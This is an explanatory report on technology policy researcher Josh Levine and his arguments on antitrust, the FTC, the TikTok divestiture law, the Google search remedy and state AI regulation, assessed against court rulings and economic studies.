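# Josh Levine on technology competition, antitrust and AI policy

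## Josh Levine's career and the policy questions he works on

Joshua Levine, who signs some of his work as Josh, is a technology policy researcher in Washington, D.C. He is director of technology and statecraft at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a centre-right think tank. This report focuses on his writing about competition among large digital platforms and government rules for AI. He has also published on Chinese-made network equipment, undersea cables and quantum computing.

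### Career and titles

Levine graduated from Tulane University in May 2021 with a BA in political economy. According to his biography at the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute in Washington, he interned at the Pelican Institute, a free-market group in Louisiana, and was an outreach associate at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He then joined the Forum as a technology and innovation policy analyst. According to a later biography at George Mason University, he worked on competition in digital markets, data privacy and AI at the Forum. In a comment dated 2 February 2024, he and Danny Doherty advised the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology on the AI tasks that a presidential order had given it.

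Soon afterwards he moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Its *Quarterly Activities Update, Q1 2024* (2024), a letter to supporters, welcomed him as manager of technology policy, to work on competition policy and emerging technologies. He still had that job on 28 January 2025, when he discussed copyright and AI on the foundation's podcast, *The Dynamist*. By March 2025 the foundation's staff page listed him as a research fellow, and he still held that position at the end of the year, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q4 2025* (2025).

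His current title, director of technology and statecraft, dates from early 2026. It appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q1 2026* (2026) and on his author page at Tech Policy Press, an online magazine. His page at the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, still listed him as manager in June 2026, and his page at Lawfare, a national security law site, still listed him as research fellow in August. The Federalist Society generally prints speakers' biographies unedited, which probably explains its outdated listing.

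Levine trained at institutions that lean towards free markets, and he has written for two others that do, the Cato Institute and the magazine Reason. Some of his positions are not ones that background would suggest. In *Introducing the Mobile Trilemma*, Levine (2026) criticised Apple for keeping rival browser engines off the iPhone and treated private companies' control of a market as a problem in its own right.

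### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a nonprofit that began in Silicon Valley in 2014 under the names Lincoln Labs and Lincoln Network. It announced its present name in its *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023). Its headquarters are now on Capitol Hill, and its *About* page lists its fields as technology and statecraft, frontier AI, governance, energy and infrastructure, and science. Its philanthropic supporters have included Arnold Ventures, Coefficient Giving, the Hewlett and Knight foundations, Stand Together Trust and the Sarah Scaife Foundation. The corporate supporters and event sponsors it names include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

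Some of these companies have a direct stake in what Levine writes about. Alphabet owns Google, one of the two firms whose control of smartphones he examines. Mozilla makes a browser engine that Apple's rules keep off the iPhone. Waymo and Uber, also supporters, would gain from the robotaxi rules he has asked for in Washington. But the list doesn't give amounts and mixes donors with event sponsors, so it doesn't show who paid for what. The supporters' interests also conflict, as two of them, Yelp and DuckDuckGo, have long complained about Google.

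Under what FAI calls its open voice policy, staff may disagree with one another in public, and the organisation generally takes no position of its own. A colleague's article is therefore not evidence of what Levine thinks. In 2025, for example, Evan Swarztrauber, then a senior fellow, led a coalition letter asking that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division receive the full merger filing fees, but this doesn't show that Levine agrees. The same caution applies to *The Ansible*, the technology and statecraft team's newsletter, where FAI credits posts on cloud contracts and AI personalities to the team as a whole.

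### The policy terms

Much of the debate Levine takes part in is about whether to use antitrust enforcement or ex ante regulation, which sets rules in advance. In antitrust enforcement, an agency or an injured company has to prove in court that a particular merger or practice harms competition. In *Epic Games v. Google*, filed in August 2020, a jury found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly over Android app distribution. The appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025.

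Ex ante regulation means rules that tell firms in advance what they may do. A regulator can act on a breach without proving that it harmed competition. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, required Apple to allow rival browser engines, the software that turns a website's code into a page on the screen. Levine draws on both this law and the Google case. Advance rules work faster than court cases, but they are not fitted to the facts of one firm and can catch conduct that does no harm. An antitrust case can also produce something very like a standing rule. In July 2024 the European Commission ended a case over contactless payments on the iPhone by making Apple's promises of access legally binding.

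In the United States, much of this work falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Both roles rest on Section 5 of its founding statute, which forbids "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC has brought both kinds of case against Facebook. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle consumer protection charges that it had misled users about their privacy. In 2020 the FTC sued it under competition law over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp; a federal judge ruled for the company in November 2025. Levine urged a Senate subcommittee to fund more technologists and economists at the FTC, in testimony that appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2024* (2024).

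Preemption determines whether a state may regulate at all. When Congress passes a law, it can displace state laws on the same matter, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. It can also set a minimum and let states go further, as federal medical privacy law does. So a fight over preemption is usually about how much state law a federal bill would displace and what Congress would put in its place.

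Airlines are also the textbook case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms or interest groups it was meant to constrain. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the American airline business from 1938, and over the next four decades it protected the established airlines by admitting no new carrier to the main long-distance routes.

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A developer that keeps its parameters private can cut off a customer or withdraw a model, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have already copied. Congress has taken up the subject. In written testimony for a House hearing in June, Chilson (2026)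 cited a draft bill called the Open-Source AI Leadership Act and reports on the advance of Chinese open-weight models.

### Publications

Levine mostly writes short articles for policy magazines, and he publishes a longer paper once or twice a year. Many of these pieces have a co-author. He writes most often with Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel, on data and copyright, and with the scientist Prineha Narang, a non-resident senior fellow at FAI, on quantum technology.

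Levine's work includes interviews, talks and official comments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q3 2024* (2024) includes an interview on digital regulation and the risks of Chinese hardware. The foundation's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2025* (2025) includes a comment to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, on licences for undersea cables, and a talk on how access to training data affects competition between AI models. In summer 2025, he spoke to the Wall Street Journal about training AI models on copyrighted material, according to the foundation's *Quarterly Update, Q3 2025* (2025).

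In 2026 he moderated a panel on AI and competition at the America First Antitrust Forum, and Bloomberg quoted him on transparency requirements for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) also includes a comment he signed with five colleagues on the contract terms under which federal agencies buy AI. The comment counts as his view because he signed it, though it is a joint text.

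The table below lists his main publications since he joined the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). Where it gives only a quarter, the date is that of FAI's letter for that quarter. The exact dates in June 2025 come from his FAI biography. The chapter on foreign data is in *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), a joint collection by FAI and other policy groups. The smartphone paper is *The Mobile Trilemma* (2026), by Levine and Luke Hogg.

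| Date | Work | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | "TikTok Divestiture Bill Balances National Security and Competition" | FAI | The bill to make ByteDance sell TikTok |
| Q2 2024 | "Don't Make the FTC the Digital Regulator" | RealClearMarkets | The FTC's powers over digital markets |
| Q2 2024 | "Is the TikTok Bill a Bill of Attainder?" | Federalist Society | Whether the TikTok law unconstitutionally punishes one company |
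| Q2 2024 | "Into the Breach" | National Interest | Chinese espionage through internet routers |
| Q3 2024 | "The COPIED Act's Copyright Poison-Pill" | FAI | A Senate bill on the origin of digital content |
| Q3 2024 | "The ROUTERS Act Outlines the Path to Greater Digital Security" | Broadband Breakfast | A bill for a federal study of foreign-made routers |
| Q2 2025 | "Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI", with Hwang | *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* | Data from abroad for American AI |
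| Q2 2025 | "In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle", with Hwang | Lawfare | Copyright and AI training |
| 4 June 2025 | "Securing America's Digital Lifelines" | National Interest | Undersea cables |
| 9 June 2025 | "Welcome, All Web Crawlers" | FAI | FAI's decision to let bots copy its website |
| 10 June 2025 | "Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation" | Cato Institute | AI rules below the federal level |
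| Q3 2025 | "After Fair Use", produced with Hwang and Samuel Roland | FAI | A collection of papers on copyright and AI |
| Q4 2025 | Four articles on quantum technology, with Narang | War on the Rocks | Manufacturing, supply chains and federal support |
| Q4 2025 | "Security Under the Sea", with Edward Cimerman | National Interest | Capacity to repair undersea cables |
| Q4 2025 | "Laying the Foundation for America's Space Future", with Narang | Space News | American space policy |
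| Q1 2026 | "The Data Crunch", with Hwang | FAI | Opening federal data to AI developers |
| 20 April 2026 | *The Mobile Trilemma*, with Hogg | FAI | Privacy, security and integration in smartphones |
| 5 May 2026 | "Introducing the Mobile Trilemma" | Tech Policy Press | A short version of the smartphone paper |
| Q2 2026 | "Politics Keeps D.C.'s Autonomous Vehicles Roadblocked" | City Journal | Robotaxis in Washington |

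Levine also wrote "Life, Liberty, and the Right To Shitpost", an essay in Reason about generative AI and free expression. Its byline lists him as a research fellow, which suggests that it dates from 2025.

"Welcome, All Web Crawlers" is a partial exception to the open voice policy. In the post, Levine explains why FAI made it official policy to let AI developers collect anything on its site, so he was speaking for the institution as well as for himself.

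It is hard to establish how much influence this work has had. Letters from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) to its supporters, whom it also asks for donations, link the work to several later decisions. Congress told the government's development finance agency to consider supporting undersea cables, which Levine had written about. The White House and the Commerce Department announced $2 billion for quantum companies and foundries, and FAI wrote that the news "validates the case" Levine and Narang had made. Charles Allen, a member of Washington's city council, introduced a bill to allow driverless ridesharing. In each case officials did something close to what Levine had recommended, but many other people wanted the same things, and FAI offers no evidence that the officials acted because of him.

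## The FTC, the American Privacy Rights Act and the TikTok divestiture law

In the spring of 2024, Levine opposed the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), a general privacy bill for American businesses, because he thought it would give the FTC too much power. That same spring, he supported a bill requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market.

### What the privacy bill would have done

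Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released a draft of APRA on 5 April 2024. A similar bill had stalled after 2022. According to ITIF's *Privacy Bill Faceoff* (2024), Californian lawmakers thought the earlier bill was weaker than their state's privacy law, and Cantwell wanted individuals to have a stronger right to sue. The new draft offered a compromise on both points. CSIS's *Modernizing U.S. Commercial Privacy Standards for a Digital Economy* explains that the draft would have overridden state privacy laws that conflicted with it but left state consumer protection and civil rights laws in place.

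Levine was more interested in what the bill would do to the FTC. In *Don't Make the FTC the Digital Regulator*, an op-ed for RealClearMarkets, he counted four areas of data privacy and security in which the agency would write binding rules and nine more in which it would issue guidance on how to comply. "Large data holders", including the big social media platforms and data brokers, would have had to assess the impact of their algorithms and their use of data, and give the FTC audits of a product's design before releasing it. Any violation would have counted as an unfair or deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act, so the FTC would also have enforced the rules it wrote.

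### Levine's three objections

Levine's first objection was that writing rules takes staff away from enforcing the law. He thought the FTC under Lina Khan, its chair from 2021 to January 2025, was especially unfit for more work. It had already proposed more rules, with higher projected costs, than under any other chair since 2005. Career staff were leaving in large numbers, which he blamed on Khan's refusal to listen to them or follow normal procedures.

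The FTC is indeed small. Khan put its staff at around 1,200 at a Brookings (2023) event that October. But she also said that it had filed two major monopolisation lawsuits in the previous month, while several rulemakings were under way, so working on new rules had not stopped it from suing. A better example for Levine is the FTC's ban on non-compete clauses in employment contracts. The agency proposed the ban in 2023, a federal judge in Texas struck it down in August 2024, and the FTC dropped its appeal a year later, so its work on the ban produced no rule.

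APRA would have avoided that problem. The Texas judge held that Congress had never given the FTC the power to write such a rule, and APRA would have granted the agency's powers explicitly. APRA would also have let the FTC use the ordinary procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act, which is quicker than the one the agency must normally follow for consumer protection rules. Congress can fix a staff shortage with more funding, as Levine himself urged in his Senate testimony that quarter.

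Second, he argued that the new powers would let the FTC shape markets and products. The bill's thresholds were meant to exempt small and medium-sized firms, but he expected the rules to cover far more commercial activity than Congress intended. He cited the example of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), under which the FTC writes rules on the data that websites collect from children under 13.

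His third objection was that the impact assessments were based on a presumption that new technology was harmful. A firm that had to justify a feature to the FTC before launch might decide not to launch it. Levine called this "regulation by raised eyebrow", meaning that an agency can change firms' behavior by showing displeasure, without issuing an order.

He also found a gap in the protection the bill gave to firms that filed these reports. The FTC generally could not have based an enforcement case on those reports, but it could have done so if the firm, like Facebook, was already under a consent decree, a settlement whose terms the agency enforces for years. Levine worried that large platforms could hold features back, hurting the small businesses that advertise through them or build products on them. That is plausible, though he gave no case of it happening. There is also a decent argument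 for the exception, since these firms have already settled charges with the agency. The exception would more likely lead them to write less candid reports.

### The evidence from COPPA and GDPR

Levine cited no study for COPPA or for his other example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though economists have studied the effects of both.

He claimed that complying with COPPA was so difficult that companies and video makers moved their money elsewhere, leaving fewer products for children, and that the rules had failed to protect children's data anyway. YouTube provides a good test, because it settled FTC charges under COPPA in 2019 and then stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos made for children. In *COPPAcalypse?* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues compared children's channels with others before and after the change, using a sample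 of 5,066 top American channels. The children's channels produced 13% less content and their views fell by 22%. Output and viewing also became more concentrated among the largest children's channels.

This supports Levine on the supply of products for children, but not his claim that the rules failed, because output fell after YouTube stopped using children's data to target advertisements, a use COPPA is meant to limit. YouTube also made the change as a result of an enforcement case, the tool Levine prefers, almost two decades after the FTC first wrote the rule.

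Levine wrote that under GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, small and medium-sized firms in Europe had declined while large technology firms had earned more from advertising. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising companies.

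The effect on apps was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new apps fell by half.

So Levine was right about the direction, although neither study measured what he claimed. His claims were about firms and revenue, while the studies measured apps and websites' share of business. Europe's experience is also an imperfect guide to APRA. GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, including small ones, but APRA had exemptions for smaller firms. The comparison works only if Levine was right that those exemptions would fail.

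### The case for a digital regulator

Levine wanted the FTC to concentrate on enforcing existing law. Many people who want a digital regulator think such enforcement takes too long. The economist Fiona Scott Morton (2023) told a Senate committee that a trial is followed by the judge's written opinion, hearings on remedies, appeals, and perhaps a return to the first court. The Justice Department, for example, sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and the trial began in September 2023. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and chose a remedy in September 2025. Appeals followed both decisions, according to Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*. The remedy binds only Google, so another search engine that did the same things would need a separate case.

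In 2023 the FTC failed to stop Meta from buying Within, a virtual reality developer, and failed to win an order halting Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, according to Brookings' *Does tech need a regulatory antitrust alternative after the Microsoft-Activision decision?* (2023).

Privacy is a more basic problem for Levine's position, because enforcement needs a law to enforce. A company that collects a great deal of data but follows its own privacy policy has often broken no federal law. APRA would have added requirements, such as letting people opt out of targeted advertising, according to AEI's *The Expansive and Expensive American Privacy Rights Act*. Levine agreed that the lack of consistent privacy rules was worth fixing, but he doesn't say in his op-ed what kind of statute he would accept. In a discussion published by the Mercatus Center, the law professor Christopher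 Yoo noted that advance rules and case-by-case enforcement can replace each other but can also work together.

APRA never got out of committee. R Street Institute's *Congress Has a Fresh Chance to Pass a Comprehensive Data Privacy Law* attributes this to disputes over the bill's exceptions to preemption, its rules for AI and automated decisions, and its right for individuals to sue. Levine's complaint about algorithm assessments overlaps with the second dispute, but his main complaint, about the FTC's rulemaking, is not among the three. Congress has since taken up another privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act. In its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, the privacy group EPIC asked Congress to limit data collection to what a product reasonably requires, a standard that was in APRA's predecessor.

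### Why Levine supported a forced sale of TikTok

Levine made his case for the TikTok bill in March 2024, in *TikTok Divestiture Bill Balances National Security and Competition*, an article for FAI. The bill gave ByteDance about six months to find a buyer not controlled by a "foreign adversary" country. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok as president, now opposed the bill because he thought it would strengthen Facebook. Levine took this objection seriously. TikTok was a real rival to Meta and Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and a ban would have helped both.

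Levine argued that a sale of TikTok would let Americans keep the app and end the Chinese government's hold over it. He named as possible buyers Microsoft and Oracle, which had both tried to buy TikTok before, and Bobby Kotick, the former head of Activision. Regulators were unlikely to let Meta or Alphabet buy it, so a sale would probably bring a new company into social media. He also expected TikTok to become more popular once it was free of suspicion, because quarterly downloads had dropped during Trump's attempted ban in 2020 and after a congressional hearing in March 2023. Two drops are weak evidence for that, and the first followed an unusual surge at the start of 2020.

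A court later agreed with Levine that TikTok competes with Meta. In its case over Instagram and WhatsApp, the FTC wanted to leave TikTok and YouTube out of the market it accused Meta of monopolising. Judge James Boasberg refused to exclude them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*.

The weak point was the possibility that China would block the sale. The bill would then work as a ban, and the competition benefit would disappear because Meta and Alphabet would pick up TikTok's users. Levine wrote that a blocked sale would only strengthen the security case against the app, which may be true. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) criticized some of the bill's defenders for presenting it as just a divestiture when it would ban the app if no sale went through.

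President Biden signed the law in April 2024, with the deadline extended to nine months. ByteDance missed it. The app stayed available largely because Trump, who was back in office and now supported TikTok, repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of the American business to a joint venture whose investors include Oracle, and kept just under 20%. TikTok survived as a competitor, as Levine had hoped, but only because the president didn't enforce the law on time.

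### The bill of attainder objection

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. Opponents of the TikTok bill said it was one because it named TikTok and ByteDance. Levine and Joel Thayer responded to this argument in April 2024 in *Is the TikTok Bill a Bill of Attainder?*, written for the Federalist Society.

Courts ask whether a law singles someone out and whether it punishes them. Levine and Thayer cited two laws that failed this test. In *United States v. Lovett*, the Supreme Court rejected a law that cut off the salaries of certain federal employees because of their past links to communism. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki*, an appeals court rejected a New York law that made one electricity company bear costs it had already incurred. Both laws punished past conduct, whereas Levine and Thayer argued that the TikTok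 bill dealt with a future risk and that its penalties would apply only if ByteDance still owned the app after the deadline. The bill also covered other apps under the control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They compared it with federal bans on buying from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and the Russian software company Kaspersky, which courts had upheld as protective measures.

Some of these points are weaker than others. Huawei and Kaspersky lost government customers, whereas ByteDance stood to lose the whole American market for TikTok. Levine and Thayer also wrote that ByteDance's right to challenge the law in court removed any concern about due process. But the employees in *Lovett* also challenged the law against them in court, and the Supreme Court still held that it was a bill of attainder.

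The main argument of Levine's two articles held up in court. In December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the attainder claim, ruling that the law was not a punishment. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on a different question, freedom of speech. FIRE, a free speech group, had argued that the law violated the First Amendment, an objection the articles don't discuss.

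### Does the TikTok law fit his preference for enforcement?

Congress passed a law that named TikTok and set a deadline for its divestiture. The government did not have to prove in court that TikTok had harmed anyone.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if Levine's objection is to agencies with broad discretion. APRA would have left many important choices to the FTC, while the TikTok law imposed one obligation that Congress itself defined. Levine praised the bill on this ground, writing that it did not expand federal authority to "unilaterally ban technologies it finds objectionable". That reading is doubtful, because the law also lets the president designate other apps as threats if they have the required foreign ownership. Matzko and Huddleston, critics at the Cato Institute, warned that a 20% stake held by shareholders from an adversary country could be enough, and that hundreds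 of American companies might already qualify. If Levine opposed APRA because of the discretion it gave the FTC, he should have worried more about the discretion the TikTok law gives the president.

### Google, the other antitrust cases and AICOA

Levine's fullest statement on an antitrust case is about Google. Judge Amit Mehta had found that Google illegally kept its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google spent $26.3 billion on such deals in 2021, about $20 billion of it with Apple. In *Searching for a Solution*, Levine (2025) compared three possible remedies to tools. Among them were Google's own offer of looser contracts, a "rubber mallet" that would change little, and the Justice Department's plan, a "sledgehammer" that included a forced sale of the Chrome browser.

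He preferred a "claw hammer", which would end the default payments and open Google's search index, its constantly updated database of web pages, to competitors. He didn't expect much from ending the payments alone. Users tend to stay with the search engine they know, and Mozilla, which depends on Google's money, might be unable to maintain its browser engine. He put more faith in access to the index, with a pilot within the first six months, fines if Google delayed, and technical measures to protect users' privacy.

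Levine worried that a new owner might run Chrome worse than Google had, though a year earlier he had been confident that TikTok would find a suitable buyer. The security threat explains why he accepted the risk with TikTok, but not why he thought the risk was so much smaller.

Mehta's September 2025 decision gave him part of what he wanted. Google kept Chrome but could no longer sign exclusive deals and had to share some search data, as Fortune (2025) reported. Competitors could get a one-time copy of the search index at marginal cost and some data on what users search for and click, according to Michigan Public (2025). But Google could still pay to be the default search engine. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* criticised the decision for not addressing the conduct at the centre of the case.

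Levine was willing to have a committee of outside experts supervise Google's data sharing for years, which is quite an interventionist position for someone who opposed giving the FTC new powers. Unlike those powers, however, the remedy applied only to Google and followed a court's finding that the company had broken the law. He appears to have written no similar article on the government's cases against Meta or Apple, although his later smartphone paper criticises Apple's restrictions on rival browsers.

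The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA), which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley reintroduced in June 2026, would drop the requirement of a court finding. It would restrict the largest platforms from favouring their own products, among other practices. The Digital Progress Institute, Public Knowledge and 14 others supported the bill in the *AICOA Coalition Letter*, signed in April 2026. Their main example was Amazon, which they said takes 45 to 50 cents of every dollar outside sellers earn on its site, up from 19 in 2014. ITIF's *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S.4746)* (2026) argues that the bill picks out firms by size without proof of market power, and for most practices makes the firm prove that it did no harm.

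Neither Levine nor FAI signed either letter, and he appears to have published nothing on the bill. People he has worked with are on both sides. Thayer is president of the Digital Progress Institute, and the technology director at the American Action Forum, Levine's former employer, signed the opposing letter in a personal capacity. Levine's objections to APRA suggest he would dislike a broad set of advance rules for platforms. But he has also used Europe's Digital Markets Act, which AICOA resembles, in his argument for opening up the iPhone, so his position on AICOA is hard to guess.

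## State AI laws and the federal role

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Levine's longest argument about AI law, *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, on 10 June 2025. In it, Levine (2025) asked state and local lawmakers to consider what their rules would prevent as well as what they would protect. He wanted them to study AI first, check whether existing law already covered the harm they had in mind, and let firms experiment under supervision.

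### The opportunity cost argument

Opportunity cost is what someone gives up by choosing one course over another. Levine's example is a limited research budget, where funding one project means giving up another. In the short run, he wrote, a regulation costs what the government spends to administer it plus the output that firms lose. In the long run, the loss is the products that the rule kept from being developed. Voters rarely notice this loss because they can't see what is missing, such as a medicine that was never developed.

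Levine expected the long-run harm to be large for AI because many people think it is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. Such a technology improves many industries and prompts further inventions in them, so a rule written with chatbots in mind might hold back uses that legislators never considered. He gave the example of factories that run robots with machine learning. If a manufacturer needed approval every time it altered a model or gave it a new task, the approvals would bring back the costs it had adopted the software to avoid.

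### Why he worried about states in particular

Two clauses of the Constitution divide power between the federal government and the states. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade between states, such as an Iowa farmer's sale of corn to a popcorn company in Louisiana. The Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail when state law conflicts with it. Levine explained that if several states passed conflicting rules on AI audits, Congress could replace them all with one standard.

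Levine wrote that states are free to regulate as they see fit where there is no federal law. That isn't quite right, because courts use the Commerce Clause to strike down some state laws that discriminate against trade from other states or burden it too heavily. But this limit is weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from outside the state. An AI company therefore could not count on the courts to strike down a demanding California law just because it affected products in other states.

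This makes Levine's worry about the "Sacramento Effect" more serious. He feared that suppliers would design their products around the rules of the largest states, crowding out the choices of smaller ones. The phrase plays on the "Brussels Effect", in which companies around the world tend to follow European rules because the European market is so large. California is big enough to have a similar influence inside the United States.

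He also doubted that states could enforce complicated AI laws, because their governments often lack technical staff. That concern is fair, but it also applies to his own proposal, since officials can't usefully supervise an experiment with a product they don't understand.

Levine thought states could do more good with powers they already use. They could ease the land-use and environmental rules that make data centres expensive, and see whether AI would let more people enter licensed professions. He warned against "robot taxes" on firms that automate work and "link taxes" on websites that link to other people's content.

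### Which state laws he objected to

Citing the consulting firm MultiState, Levine reported that state legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and that fewer than 100 became law. He sorted the enacted laws into three categories.

By May 2024, 28 states had passed laws to study AI in some way. These were the largest group of state AI laws, and Levine approved of them. Another group dealt with liability for AI-generated content. Eighteen states had made it a crime to create deepfake pornography of people without their consent, and 14 had laws on deepfakes in elections. Levine accepted the purpose of these laws but feared that broader ones would restrict speech. Louisiana's governor had vetoed a deepfake bill for that reason.

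He considered the remaining class, model regulation, the greatest threat to AI because it burdened the technology itself. He named only two states with such laws, Colorado and Utah, which were the first to pass them.

Levine named only two laws of the kind that worried him most, and he liked one of them, so the problem was smaller than the 600 bills suggest. His concern has since become more realistic because California and New York have both passed laws on the safety of the most powerful models.

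### Colorado and Utah

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that substantially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Developers also had to document each system's known risks. The businesses had to assess each system's impact, tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them, and offer them an appeal.

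Levine wrote that Colorado's AI law embraced the precautionary principle, which he defined as prohibiting innovations until someone shows they are safe. This overstates the law's restrictions, since companies didn't need the state's permission to launch a product and most uses of AI fell outside the main requirements. But the law did make firms look for harms in advance, and the paperwork would have cost them money. Governor Jared Polis, who signed it in May 2024, said he was worried it would deter the industry, and dozens of the state's startups and small businesses told him the same.

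Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, also from 2024, requires much less of companies. A business can't escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI. As first passed, the act also required people in licensed occupations, such as doctors, to disclose when customers were dealing with generative AI, and other businesses to disclose it if asked. Levine admired the act's regulatory sandbox, which lets a state AI office sign an agreement with a company that relaxes particular rules for a limited time while officials watch the results. In January 2026, for example, Utah announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew some prescriptions under such an agreement.

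Levine preferred this approach because it lets companies try a product with some protection from liability and helps officials find out which rules get in the way. He also pointed to an older Utah sandbox for legal services as a model for other states.

But Colorado and Utah were addressing different problems. Colorado's legislators were concerned about people who lose a job or a loan because of a biased system, and Utah's sandbox gives those people nothing beyond their existing rights. A sandbox also works only where there is a rule to relax. Doctronic needed relief because the law restricts who may prescribe medicine. A company that sells hiring software needs no licence, so it has little reason to enter a sandbox, and officials would learn little about its product from one. A state that studies a technology may also still decide to regulate it. In 2025 Utah passed new rules for mental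 health chatbots, which its AI office had been examining.

Levine's prediction was never tested in Colorado. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Because the original duties never took effect, nobody can measure what they would have cost or whom they would have protected.

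### Deepfakes, likenesses and biased algorithms

Levine had already argued that the law should punish harmful acts instead of restricting the tools people use to commit them. In his Reason essay *Life, Liberty, and the Right To Shitpost*, he described generative AI as a tool of free expression, in the tradition of the American founders' pamphlets and rude cartoons. He backed the SHIELD Act, a bill he said would extend the law on child pornography to synthetic images, and suggested treating AI-assisted fraud similarly.

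Levine was more worried about "right of publicity" laws, which let people sue over the use of their name, image or likeness. These laws traditionally covered commercial uses such as advertisements. He warned that newer, broader versions could require people to ask Donald Trump or Kamala Harris for permission before generating a satirical cartoon of them.

Punishing the person who makes a deepfake works well when the police can find them, but often they can't because the user is anonymous or abroad. The developer can sometimes stop the abuse at its source. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and of children, until the company restricted the tool. Levine wrote that the law should not "unduly saddle" developers with liability, but he didn't rule it out altogether. In the Cato paper, he treated how to divide responsibility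 between users and developers as an open question.

His argument about bias is weaker. Levine objected to laws that require developers to test models for discrimination before release and monitor them afterwards. "Intent matters," he wrote, and a model designed to discriminate would already violate civil rights law. But American civil rights law doesn't depend only on intent. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a hiring test that screens out far more members of one race or sex, unless the needs of the job justify the test. This matters for AI because a model trained on past hiring decisions can reproduce their bias without anyone intending it.

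In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a disparate impact claim to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* against a company whose software screens job applicants. The case partly supports Levine, since it suggests that existing law can apply to AI developers without a new statute. But the claim would fail under the intent standard he recommends. Rejected applicants also rarely know that software played a part, a problem that Colorado's notice requirement addressed.

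### How large is the opportunity cost?

Levine never estimates the opportunity cost of any law. To do so, he would need to know how much AI will add to the economy, how much of that gain the law would delay or block, and how much harm it would prevent. He gives figures only for the potential gain.

A rough calculation shows why the missing numbers matter. Suppose AI adds 7% to a state's output over ten years in equal steps. A law that delayed every use of AI by one year would leave output about 0.7% lower during that decade, a large loss. If the law delayed only a twentieth of those uses, the loss would be about 0.035%, and preventing a modest amount of discrimination or fraud might justify that loss. Colorado's law covered a limited set of decisions, so legislators most need to know what share of AI uses it would have affected.

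Levine cited forecasts by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise global GDP by 2 to 10% "in the next few years", though he called them "incredibly bullish". That timescale is too short for the best-known forecast, Goldman's 7% over ten years, which Levine had reported in 2024.

Levine's other evidence was a comparison with Europe. The seven largest American technology companies were worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the European Union. Of the world's 50 largest, 36 were American and three were European. American startups received 165% more venture capital in 2023 than those in the EU. He called Europe's regulation of new technology "a key culprit", naming its privacy law (GDPR) and the AI Act.

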